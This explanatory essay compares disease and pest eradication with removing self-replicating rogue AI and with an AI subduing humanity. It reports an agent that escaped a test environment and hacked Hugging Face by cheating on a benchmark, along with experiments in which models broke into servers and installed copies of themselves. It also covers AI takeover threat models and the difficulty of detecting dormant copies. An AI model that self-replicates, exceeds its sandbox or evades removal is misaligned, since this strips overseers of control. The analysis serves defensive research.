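# Eradication as an analogy for removing rogue AI and for AI subduing humans

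## What eradication means and which two campaigns are compared

Eradication is the deliberate and permanent removal of a disease or pest, so complete that efforts to control it can stop. People have eradicated two diseases worldwide. Smallpox, a viral disease that killed about three in ten people who caught its severe form, disappeared in the 1970s, and the World Health Organization declared it gone in 1980. Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and related animals, was declared eradicated in 2011. Conservation workers have also cleared rats, goats and other introduced animals from many islands. Campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed.

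Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to draw on this record of eradication campaigns. An AI system that copies itself from computer to computer resembles an infection in some ways, and people trying to remove it would face some of the same difficulties as vaccinators and rat-catchers. The record is also relevant to the opposite fear, that an AI might try to subdue humanity, which is also a large and widely scattered population. In each case, the campaigner is the side that tries to remove or subdue a population, and the target is that population. How well the biological record applies to either case depends on why its campaigns succeeded or failed.

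### Control, elimination, eradication and extinction

Scientists refined public health's graded terms for these outcomes at a workshop in March 1997. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* defines them as follows.

| Term | Result | Where | Must measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | A given area | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
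| Elimination of disease | New cases of illness fall to zero | A given area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | New infections fall to zero | A given area | Yes, to prevent return | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | New infections fall to zero for good | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists, even in laboratories | Everywhere | No | None |

The two kinds of elimination differ because an illness can disappear while its cause remains. Vaccinating mothers prevents tetanus in newborns, yet the bacterium stays in the soil. Eradication differs from both because the disease cannot return from another country after the campaign ends. The American Society for Microbiology's *Disease Eradication* gives the contrasting example of cholera, which could return to Peru after being eliminated there because the bacterium persisted in other countries. Smallpox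 has been eradicated, but it is not extinct because laboratories still hold the virus.

Not everyone keeps to these terms. CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report* records that in June 1998 eight specialists, Dowdle among them, suggested replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication", because many languages have one word for both elimination and eradication. Pest managers already use "eradication" in this regional sense. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020), it means that a campaign with a fixed end has cleared every wild population out of a chosen area for good. On Dowdle's scale, clearing an island of goats while goats survive elsewhere is elimination, even if it is mainly a wide sea that prevents their return. An argument from the record therefore has only two cases that show what worldwide eradication takes, because the long list of cleared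 islands is evidence about elimination.

### What a campaign needs

Dowdle names three principal indicators that a disease is eradicable. The first is an effective intervention that interrupts transmission. The second is a practical diagnostic tool, sensitive enough to detect any infection that could be passed on and simple enough for laboratories everywhere to use. The third is that humans are essential to the agent's life cycle, meaning that it has no other vertebrate host and does not multiply in the environment. Dowdle adds that a new drug or test can make eradication feasible where it was not before, and that an animal host does not rule it out if the campaign has tools that work on the animals too. In 1993, an international task force reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases and judged only six of them eradicable.

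Bomford and O'Brien, who first published their list in 1995, give six conditions for vertebrate pests. They regard three as essential.

Eradication requires removing animals faster than the population replaces them, at every population density. The survivors of a cull have more food and breed faster, and they are harder to find. On New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers under 3,000 hectares, hunters needed 1,000 hunter-days to find and kill the last feral goat. Immigration must also be zero. California once counted 27 successful eradications of insect species, but 15 of them were of the same fruit fly. Finally, every animal that can breed must be at risk from some method. Trapping alone would miss animals that inherit a wariness of traps, so the managers who cleared possums from Kapiti Island combined traps, poison and trained dogs.

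The remaining conditions determine whether eradication is a better choice than indefinite control. Managers must be able to detect animals at low density, the benefits must justify the cost, and there must be social and political support. Whether the benefits justify the cost depends heavily on how much one discounts the future. In Bomford and O'Brien's hypothetical example, a campaign pays for itself over 30 years at a zero discount rate but not at 10 per cent. Politics can also stop a technically sound campaign. When the United States Navy began shooting goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, an animal-welfare group sued, and the navy had to fall back on nonlethal methods that did not work. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had removed a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

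The two lists overlap heavily, but they aren't fully independent, since Bomford and O'Brien drew partly on a study of human disease campaigns. They differ on detection. Dowdle counts it among the primary requirements, whereas Bomford and O'Brien call it desirable, as do Byrom and Parkes in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*. This is probably because the methods differ. A helicopter can spread poison bait over a whole island without anyone seeing a rat, but health workers who vaccinate around each outbreak have to find it first. Even after blind baiting, managers must decide when to stop. Byrom and Parkes point out that this is a statistical problem, because managers who have found no animals still have to estimate the probability that none remain. They also add a rule that the campaign must do no net harm, which fits under cost.

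Merged, the lists give six conditions. The seventh line below is an assumption that appears in neither.

1. The campaigner removes members faster than the population replaces them, at every density down to the last few.
2. Some method reaches every member that can reproduce.
3. No reservoir, meaning a place where the target survives out of the campaign's reach, and no immigration can restock the cleared area.
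4. The campaigner can detect members when few remain, including those that show no outward sign.
5. The benefits of finishing exceed the costs, among them the damage that the campaign itself does, and finishing is a better bargain than control.
6. Political support lasts until the last member is gone.
7. The target does not plan.

Dowdle's "effective intervention" covers the first two lines. The requirement that humans be essential to the pathogen's life cycle corresponds to the third, because an animal host is a reservoir.

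Nobody had reason to write down the seventh line, because no virus or rat had ever planned against a campaign. Planning here means foreseeing the campaigner's measures and acting in advance to defeat them. During the 12-year Raoul Island campaign, goats that survived one cull became better at avoiding hunters and dogs in the next, but learning from one hunt did not prepare them for a different kind. The closest examples of planning opponents in the record are other people. Bomford and O'Brien report a belief that recreational hunters in Australia released goats to keep up their sport, and a court case set back the San Clemente campaign.

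In both imagined campaigns, the target might have this ability itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its response scheme on the distinction between accidents, which stop once someone breaks the link that drives them, and incidents in which an intelligent adversary adapts and works against the response. Assumption 7 therefore affects all the other lines. A campaigner who measures how fast pigs breed, or finds out whether a virus has an animal host, can expect the answer to hold next year, but a target that plans can try to change it.

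### Humans against rogue AI

In one campaign, humans try to eradicate rogue AI, meaning AI systems that run and act outside the control of any person or organisation. Vermeer's 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, defines it similarly but adds that the system behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Gruetzemacher uses a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible.

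None of these definitions requires malice. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, while trying to complete a cybersecurity benchmark. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward, who rejected the word "rogue" because the agent had done its assigned task, by cheating. His objection to the headlines is fair, but it makes little difference to a removal campaign, which still has to find and stop a program that spreads because of a badly framed task.

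One member of such a population is harder to define than one goat. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, a mathematical study of how groups of AI agents might grow, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count active AI systems rather than machines or processes. A controlling program and the subagents that act with it as one system count as a single unit. A copy of a model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, does not count until it is running and can help add more units. New members need not be copies of old ones. Agents might steal credentials and run other models, or recruit AI systems already at work, so deleting every copy of one model might still leave a population.

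This count is a sensible measure of growth but not an adequate test of eradication, because it could be zero while a copy of the weights remained on a forgotten disk. Strictly, eradication means that no rogue system is active and that no stored copy from which one could restart remains outside anyone's control. A developer might still keep the same model under guard, as laboratories keep smallpox. Deleting those copies too would be extinction, a further goal that is much harder to achieve if the model's weights have been public.

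Gruetzemacher's scheme begins with containment, a lesser success than eradication. The campaigner cuts the AI off from the data centres, networks, power and other infrastructure it depends on, and the AI may survive so long as it cannot operate freely. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone lifts those measures, because lifting them too soon would restore the original danger. In Dowdle's terms, containment is control, and neutralisation is eradication if it is complete everywhere. Gruetzemacher grants that society could begin to recover with containment alone, and that leaving some or all of the measures in place indefinitely would be a sure way to hold the threat down, though extremely costly. Computer security uses the word "eradication" more narrowly. The standard incident-response guide from the US standards institute NIST lists it as a routine step, meaning the cleaning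 of one organisation's systems, which is elimination at most.

Vermeer examines three ways to pursue a rogue AI worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, a global shutdown of the Internet, and specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. None looks reliable. Vermeer roughly estimates that hitting a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. These would badly damage the power grids that people need, and the walls of a data centre might still protect the machines inside. The fifth condition on the list, cost, is plainly hard to meet here. But Vermeer considers only an AI that threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world or is likely to. Bomford and O'Brien observe that pests are easiest to remove soon after they arrive, when they occupy a small area,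 and Vermeer's analysis does not rule out the same for software.

### AI against humans

In the other campaign, an AI acts against humans. Eradication in the strict sense would mean the death of every human being. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that a RAND team began studying this possibility with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. This was the team's starting point, not its finding, but similar arguments can be drawn from the record of past eradication campaigns, with human numbers and dispersal taking the place of the second and third conditions.

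An AI might not need to go so far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an AI that first subdues resistance, perhaps through hacked robots, and then, over periods much longer than a human life, rebuilds infrastructure under its exclusive control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that replied to the RAND study, also holds that the loss of control is the decisive event, after which an AI could take as long as it liked over any killing. On this view the target is organised resistance, meaning people's capacity to act together against a power that tries to rule them, rather than their lives. Success is control in Dowdle's sense, with resistance kept at a level the AI can tolerate. This lower goal is easier to reach, but it has a drawback that the Observatory's reply does not address. Control lasts only while the measures behind it continue, so an AI can take its time only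 if it can keep them up.

The two campaigns thus tend to aim for different levels on the same scale. Humans who only contain a rogue AI must keep expensive measures in force or risk its return, which gives them a strong reason to eradicate it. An AI that rules a living human population may have no such reason to eradicate humans.

### When the record is evidence

An argument from analogy concludes that a new case will probably turn out like a known case it resembles. The argument is good when the new case shares the features that caused the known outcome, and other resemblances don't strengthen it. Smallpox, malaria and self-copying software all spread from host to host, but smallpox has been eradicated and malaria has not, so spreading doesn't explain the difference. Smallpox could be eradicated because it had no animal host, a vaccine gave lasting protection, and the rash made cases easy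 to see. The comparison with rogue AI or with humans therefore depends on whether software or people share these features.

Bomford and O'Brien cite the ecologist Michael Usher's comparison of three British campaigns, against muskrats, coypus (large South American rodents) and mink. Muskrats and coypus were eradicated but mink were not, even though mink breed much more slowly. Usher's explanation is that mink travel much farther, so the campaign could not contain them. Three campaigns are too few to settle which trait matters most, and breeding speed still matters whenever removal is slow. But the comparison is a reason to doubt the quick argument that nobody could ever remove rogue AI because software copies itself in minutes, since the outcome also depends on how fast the copies can be removed.

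## Cheap copying, costly running and the pace of removal

An eradication campaign succeeds only if it removes its target faster than the target recovers, and campaigns on islands usually do. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts, made over more than a century, to clear introduced vertebrates from 998 islands. Of these attempts, 88 per cent succeeded. But managers mostly choose islands they think they can clear, so this rate probably overstates the chance of removing a target that nobody chose, such as a rogue AI.

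An almost complete removal of house mice failed on Gough Island in the South Atlantic. The mice arrived with nineteenth-century ships and eat the chicks of albatrosses and other seabirds. In the southern winter of 2021, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, and its partners spread poisoned bait by helicopter over the whole island, about 65 square kilometres. That December a camera recorded a live mouse, and the survivors' descendants recolonised the island.

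Baiting and hunting meet the first condition in different ways. Bait kills so quickly that breeding hardly matters, provided it kills every animal. Hunting can take years, as it did with the goats on Raoul Island, and throughout that time hunters have to kill animals faster than the animals breed. A campaign against rogue software could likewise be a single coordinated shutdown or a long search.

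### What a three-day doubling time demands

In a long search, the required pace of removal depends on the doubling time, the time a population takes to double when nothing removes its members. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a doubling time of days for a model spreading across household devices. If it is three days, the population grows each day by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. To hold it level, the campaign must remove 1 − 1/1.26 of the copies, about 21 per cent, every day. If a clean-up leaves one copy in a thousand, the survivors need about ten doublings, or 30 days, to restore the old number, because 2^10 is 1,024.

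| Doubling time | Removal that holds numbers level | Time to undo a clean-up that leaves 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% an hour | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 50% a day | 10 days |
| 3 days | 21% a day | 30 days |
| 1 week | 9% a day | 10 weeks |
| 30 days | 2% a day | 10 months |

Human populations, which take decades to double, would lie far below the last row.

Small increases in the removal rate above break-even make a campaign much shorter. With 100,000 copies at the start and a doubling time of three days, getting down to the last copy takes about 200 days if 25 per cent are removed each day, but about 25 days if 50 per cent are.

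Both figures assume that the removal rate stays the same as copies become scarce, which is the hard part of the condition to meet. A campaign might remove half the copies each day while there are more than 1,000, because infected machines are easy to find, but only a tenth each day once there are fewer. Below 1,000, the population would then grow by about 13 per cent a day despite the campaign. It would hover around 1,000 for as long as the campaign continued, so the campaign would achieve control but not eradication.

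### What a copy needs before it can run

The doubling time depends on what a new member of the population needs. People who argue that software can't be eradicated often start by pointing out, correctly, that files are easy to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model whose weights came to about 119 gigabytes. Copying them takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second.

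The file does nothing until a machine loads it. This model ran on two H100s, data-centre processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Even at the lower price, running one copy for a year would cost about $44,000. A smaller model in the same study, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), ran on a single older processor at $1 to $2 an hour. A rogue system might steal the machine time, but it would still have to find a suitable machine and keep control of it. Suitable hardware therefore limits running copies much as food and shelter limit rats. The amount available caps the number of copies, and the rate at which the system can capture more hardware limits how fast they multiply.

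Early replication tests did not check whether a model could capture a machine. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, which anyone may download, had made running copies of themselves. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90 per cent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary from a few weeks later, noted gaps in the statistics and that the copies went to a separate filesystem. A later test of a smaller Qwen model reached 70 per cent, but Air and colleagues point out that the agent again had direct access to the target machine. Spreading to machines without being given access is harder, and ordinary malware has done it for decades.

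In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into smaller steps in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. A replicating agent has to obtain resources, copy its weights out of the developer's systems, install itself on new hardware and persist there for long periods. The five leading models of the time managed many of these steps, but Black and colleagues judged that none yet posed a credible threat. They scored the steps separately, so a model could do well on most of them without completing the whole sequence.

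### Breaking in and moving on

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied whether an AI agent could both break into a machine and copy a model onto it. In most runs, a server held two isolated computing environments, one with the agent and the other with a web application that had a single security hole. The agent's instructions were to break into the application, extract the login details for the machine behind it, copy a model and the software that lets it act onto that machine, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments.

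| Model directing the attack | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% |
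| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed another model's. This still adds to the rogue population, which can include different models. The percentages exclude refusals, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. Excluding them is reasonable for a rogue system, since fine-tuning can remove refusals from an open-weight model, but as released, the model succeeded in only 7 per cent of all runs.

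Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, but most of those runs failed before a copy was running, many of them when the agent handed the copying to a second agent. Copies could also launch attacks. When the researchers started a new attack from a machine that an agent had set up, 9 per cent of runs produced a working copy, and 6 per cent did so one step further on.

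In a separate demonstration, the team gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each step used a different security hole, and all three took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

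By the arithmetic above, if every copy of Qwen3.6-27B made one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeeded, the population would double in about two and a half hours, and a campaign would have to remove a quarter of it every hour to keep it level. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the chance of detection is the same every day, defenders find about 7 per cent of intrusions a day. Even if the population took three days to double, they would need to remove copies at about three times that rate.

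But the calculation assumes an endless supply of machines like those in the test, and the paper lists several ways in which those were unusual. Each target had one easily exploited vulnerability and lacked the firewalls and intrusion detection of a real deployment. Each also stored login details for the underlying machine where an attacker could reach them through the web application, which real applications rarely do. The prompt named the target, so the agent did not have to search the internet for one. Few internet-facing servers have processors that can run these models, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The 54 minutes therefore measures only how long installation takes once a target has been found. The doubling time outside the laboratory would also include the time spent finding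 a target, which nobody has measured.

The trend in the table runs the other way. Claude rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, and Qwen3.6-27B outperformed a predecessor more than four times its size. A later paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), tested whether models could write a self-copying program whose copies could themselves produce working copies. Five frontier models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, but none of the smaller models run on the researchers' own computers did. As capable models get smaller, more computers can run them.

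### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator needs data-centre hardware. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, so each ran a piece of it. The system worked, but very slowly. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, a token being a word or part of one. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens to take over and set up another 15 boxes, the work would take about three days.

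Splitting a model this way also makes each copy fragile, because losing any one box stops the whole copy if every piece is necessary. Removing 1.5 per cent of the boxes a day, at random, would then disable about 20 per cent of the copies, close to the break-even rate for a three-day doubling time. A system that kept spare boxes, or regrouped its remaining ones, would avoid most of this weakness, so the people removing it have this advantage only until the software can do either.

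In a second experiment, the researchers planted a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself over and get a model working on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

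So the two parts of the danger have appeared in different models. The model that ran on cheap machines belongs to the size class that could not yet complete the job, and the open-weight model that completed it is considerably larger. Saxton's own trial gives some idea of how far the smallest models are from completing it. He put a one-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could operate. It switched on a garage light that was not on the list.

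Small models also got better at the setup task when earlier copies had written down advice for them. According to Nolan, the first generation succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and later generations, which had the notes, up to 84 per cent. If setup were the only obstacle and each copy made one attempt per round, that improvement would cut a three-day doubling time to about 1.8 days and raise the break-even removal rate from 21 to about 32 per cent a day. A campaign planned around the growth rate measured in its first week could therefore fall behind even if the models' weights never changed. Animals that survive a cull also breed faster, but that effect has a biological limit that managers can look up in advance.

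Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the models had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. As Saxton records, they call the eight-machine results an upper bound because of the open access, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

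For estimating how fast a removal campaign would have to work, the explicit instructions matter least, since a person could give the same instructions to an open-weight model and whatever spread as a result would still need removing. They do matter to whether an AI would start spreading on its own, a question that neither this experiment nor Palisade's was designed to answer. The missing passwords matter more because they inflate the growth rate. If only one device in fifty on a real network were as open as the test machines, a worm would spend most of its time on failed attempts, each of which would take a long time at 0.39 tokens a second.

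### A size below which a population dies out

The analysis so far assumes that each copy works alone, so a population of ten grows at the same percentage rate as one of ten thousand. Crawley and Tanaka ask what changes if AI agents cooperate. Some animals do better in company. Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. When the benefit is strong enough, a population shrinks if it is below a threshold size and grows if it is above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

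The model follows N agents through successive rounds. In each round the group makes one joint attempt to gain resources for more agents, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same round a fraction μ of the agents drops out, because defenders shut them down, for example, or their computing budget runs out. The expected growth per agent in each round is therefore

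κ × p(N) − μ

and the population grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work alone, each has a fixed chance of success q, and q takes the place of p(N). Numbers then make no difference: the population grows at any size if q exceeds μ/κ and shrinks at any size if it does not. A threshold appears only if larger groups succeed more often.

To say how much more often, Crawley and Tanaka picture an attack as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the paths to explore, and so the work, by a constant factor. They assume that each further level also solves a constant share of the cases that have failed so far, and that the group's useful work rises in proportion to its numbers. It follows that every doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by the same factor, 2^(−β), where β measures the gain from collaboration. If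 a group of n agents succeeds with probability p(n), then

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(n)) × (N/n)^(−β)

Setting this equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the threshold:

n × [(1 − p(n)) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that joint attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time. The population needs a 20 per cent success rate to break even, so at 16 agents, additions replace only half of the losses and the group dies out. β is 0.035, which means each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent. To break even, the chance of failure must fall from 0.90 to 0.80, which requires a group (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 28.9, times as large. A group of more than about 463 of the same agents would therefore be expected to grow. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a warning to laboratories that test small groups and deploy large ones.

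The result would help a removal campaign, because the last few members of a population are often the hardest to remove. If rogue agents depend on one another in the way the model describes, the campaign need only push them below the threshold, after which ordinary losses would eliminate the rest. This did not happen with the mice on Gough, where a few survivors were enough to restock the island.

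The relief has a condition attached. The losses μ include whatever the campaign itself removes, so a campaign that stops on reaching the threshold also moves the threshold. Keeping the other numbers of the example and changing only the break-even rate μ/κ gives these values:

| Break-even success rate, μ/κ | Threshold (agents) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 16 |
| 15% | 82 |
| 20% | 463 |
| 25% | about 2,900 |
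| 30% | about 21,000 |

If a campaign drives the population down to 400 and then relaxes, so that μ/κ falls from 20 to 15 per cent, the population is left at nearly five times the new threshold. Extra effort has a large effect for the same reason, and raising μ/κ from 20 to 25 per cent would doom any group of fewer than about 2,900. More capable agents lower the threshold. If 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, it would drop from 463 to about 90.

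Judged against the island record, the weakest assumption seems to be that defenders remove the same fraction of agents whatever the population's size. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting losses vary, for example because a large population attracts more attention. That would be dangerous for an eradication campaign, because losses would then fall as the population shrank. If a few dozen agents among millions of machines are as hard to find as the last goat on Raoul Island, μ could fall faster than the population does, and the threshold would disappear when the campaign was relying on it.

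Luck matters too, since the equation describes averages. If the example has 300 agents and κ is 1, so that a success doubles the group, their next joint attempt has about a 19 per cent chance of success in the model. If it works, the group gains 300 members, loses 60 and reaches 540, above the threshold. To be safe, a campaign would have to reduce the group to well below 463.

The model also assumes that resources stay plentiful, whereas the Palisade and Anthropic experiments suggest that usable machines are the scarce resource. Scarcity would lower κ as the population grew and eventually stop that growth. Crawley and Tanaka also consider several drawbacks of cooperation. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold in the example rises to about 1,714. If a shared channel limits how much the group can usefully do, the threshold is about 550, but with a somewhat smaller gain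 from collaboration, no population would grow. If crowding actively hampers large groups, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Agents good enough to succeed alone have no threshold, so a campaign against them would have to remove every one.

There is little evidence for the value of β, the crucial number. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to results that OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the rest of the example unchanged, the threshold could be anywhere from about 90 to about 1,800 agents. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test measured whether agents could write an exploit, which is only one step in adding members to a population. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but Crawley and Tanaka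 do not claim to know whether any existing population is near a threshold. They ask laboratories to measure how success changes with the number of agents before deploying groups larger than they have tested.

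## Infections and programs that show no sign

Eradication campaigns slow down near the end mainly because nobody knows where the last members of the population are. Smallpox was an exception because nearly everyone who caught it developed a rash that neighbours could recognise, and patients spread little virus before they looked ill. Health workers carried a picture of the rash from village to village and asked whether anyone had seen it. When they found a case, they isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby, a method known as ring vaccination. If they missed an outbreak, more people would soon develop the rash.

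Ring vaccination fails against silent infections, which even their carriers don't notice, because nobody can vaccinate the people around an unknown case. Other targets of eradication campaigns have been far less visible than smallpox. The polio ratios below are for people without immunity and count only paralysis as visible. They come from Famulare (2015), *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*. *Global epidemiology of yaws* estimates up to six latent infections for every visible one, and the yaws ratio below uses that upper estimate.

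| Infection | Infections per visible case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Close to 1 | Declared eradicated in 1980 |
| Yaws | Up to 7 | Returned after the campaign of 1952–64 |
| Polio, wild type 1 | About 200 | Still spreading in two countries |
| Polio, wild type 3 | About 1,150 | Last case in November 2012 |
| Polio, wild type 2 | About 1,900 | Declared eradicated in 2015 |

Wild polio type 2 was the least visible of the three types, but an international commission declared it eradicated first, as *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* records. The polio campaign vaccinates every young child it can reach, infected or not, so like poison bait on an island, it can remove a target without finding it. But when infections show no symptoms, it is hard for the campaign's managers to tell which places they have missed or when they can stop.

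### Polio's unseen infections

Suppose polio type 1, which paralyses about one in 200 of the non-immune people it infects, enters a district where nobody is immune. After 200 infections, there is still a 37 per cent chance (0.995^200) that it has paralysed no one. The chance that it has paralysed at least one person reaches 95 per cent after about 600 infections. According to *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, vaccinated people are protected from paralysis but can still carry the virus and may pass it on, so an even smaller share of infections is visible in a partly vaccinated population.

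Governments adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988. In 2026 wild polio remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but cases are rising in Afghanistan, which had 50 by early November (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026), compared with 21 in all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had 11 by the start of December (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). At 200 infections per case, the two countries' 61 cases imply roughly 12,000 infections, and probably more, since many people exposed have had some vaccine.

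Symptomless infection is only part of the reason polio persists. Some communities oppose vaccination, and people carry the virus across the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghan officials attribute their outbreak to refugees returning from Pakistan, while Herriman reports that the virus in three recent cases in Pakistan's Khyber district is genetically linked to Afghanistan. The two countries now vaccinate at the same time.

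Health authorities require at least three years without a case before certifying a region free of a polio type. Famulare asked whether Nigeria could judge sooner. His model estimates how long a chain of infections can continue before it dies out or paralyses someone. On 31 March 2015, eight months after Nigeria's last known case of wild type 1, the estimated probability that the virus had gone was 84 per cent. If no case appeared by the end of the year, the probability would be 93 per cent, even on the pessimistic assumption that surveillance detected only half of all paralytic cases. Famulare thought it would then be reasonable to conclude that Africa was free of wild polio.

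In 2016 the virus reappeared in Borno State, in Nigeria's north-east, where an insurgency had kept health workers out of many communities. The model's 93 per cent estimate left room for this, so the return does not refute it. The model also gave a low probability that a second strain, descended from the oral vaccine, was gone after four months without a case, and that strain paralysed someone in May 2015. But Famulare assumed that the location of infected people didn't matter, because surveillance would find cases everywhere in proportion to its overall sensitivity. That assumption fitted Borno badly, because surveillance was weak in the places vaccinators couldn't reach.

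### How latent yaws outlasted penicillin

Yaws is a bacterial skin disease that mostly affects children in poor, rural parts of the tropics. From 1952 to 1964 the World Health Organization and UNICEF supported a campaign against it in 46 countries. *Eradication of Yaws* (Asiedu, Fitzpatrick and Jannin, 2014) reports that health workers screened about 300 million people, treated more than 50 million with penicillin, and cut cases of yaws and two related diseases by 95 per cent, to 2.5 million.

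A yaws infection can become latent at any time. A latent case shows up only in a blood test, but it can relapse for up to five to ten years and become contagious again. With six latent infections for each visible one, a team that cured only the patients with sores would leave six-sevenths of the infections untreated. *Yaws*, a review of the eradication attempts, reports that early in the campaign, treating only visible cases reduced new infections temporarily.

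Its planners therefore extended treatment to people who looked healthy, but how many they treated depended on how common visible yaws was. Where more than 10 per cent of a village had active yaws, everyone received penicillin. Between 5 and 10 per cent, the teams treated all children under 15 and close contacts of patients, and below 5 per cent only the contacts. The campaign treated fewer healthy-looking people as visible disease became scarcer, although a conference in 1955 had concluded that success depended on reaching every infection, including latent ones. Asiedu and colleagues think the two narrower rules were unlikely to reach them all. The later paper *Insights from quantitative and mathematical modelling on the proposed 2030 goals* supports this view with a model based on data from the Solomon Islands, in which latent infections were often in different households from the visible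 ones.

Yaws resurged in the late 1970s, after governments had dismantled the specialised teams, left the remaining cases to weak general health services, and let surveillance lapse. Asiedu and colleagues mainly blame this loss of commitment, while Rinaldi (2012), in *Yaws Eradication*, also points to overlooked silent infections. The two causes are hard to separate, because a disease visible in only one carrier in seven looks nearly eradicated long before it is. The strategy the World Health Organization adopted in 2012 addresses silent infections by treating whole communities with a single oral dose of an antibiotic, whether or not anyone looks ill.

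### Dormant copies, running copies and fingerprints

Software can show at least as few outward signs as latent yaws. A dormant copy of a model's weights shows no activity and adds nothing to the electricity used by the disk that stores it. A running copy does things an observer could notice, such as reading web pages, writing code and calling other services, but legitimate AI agents do these things too.

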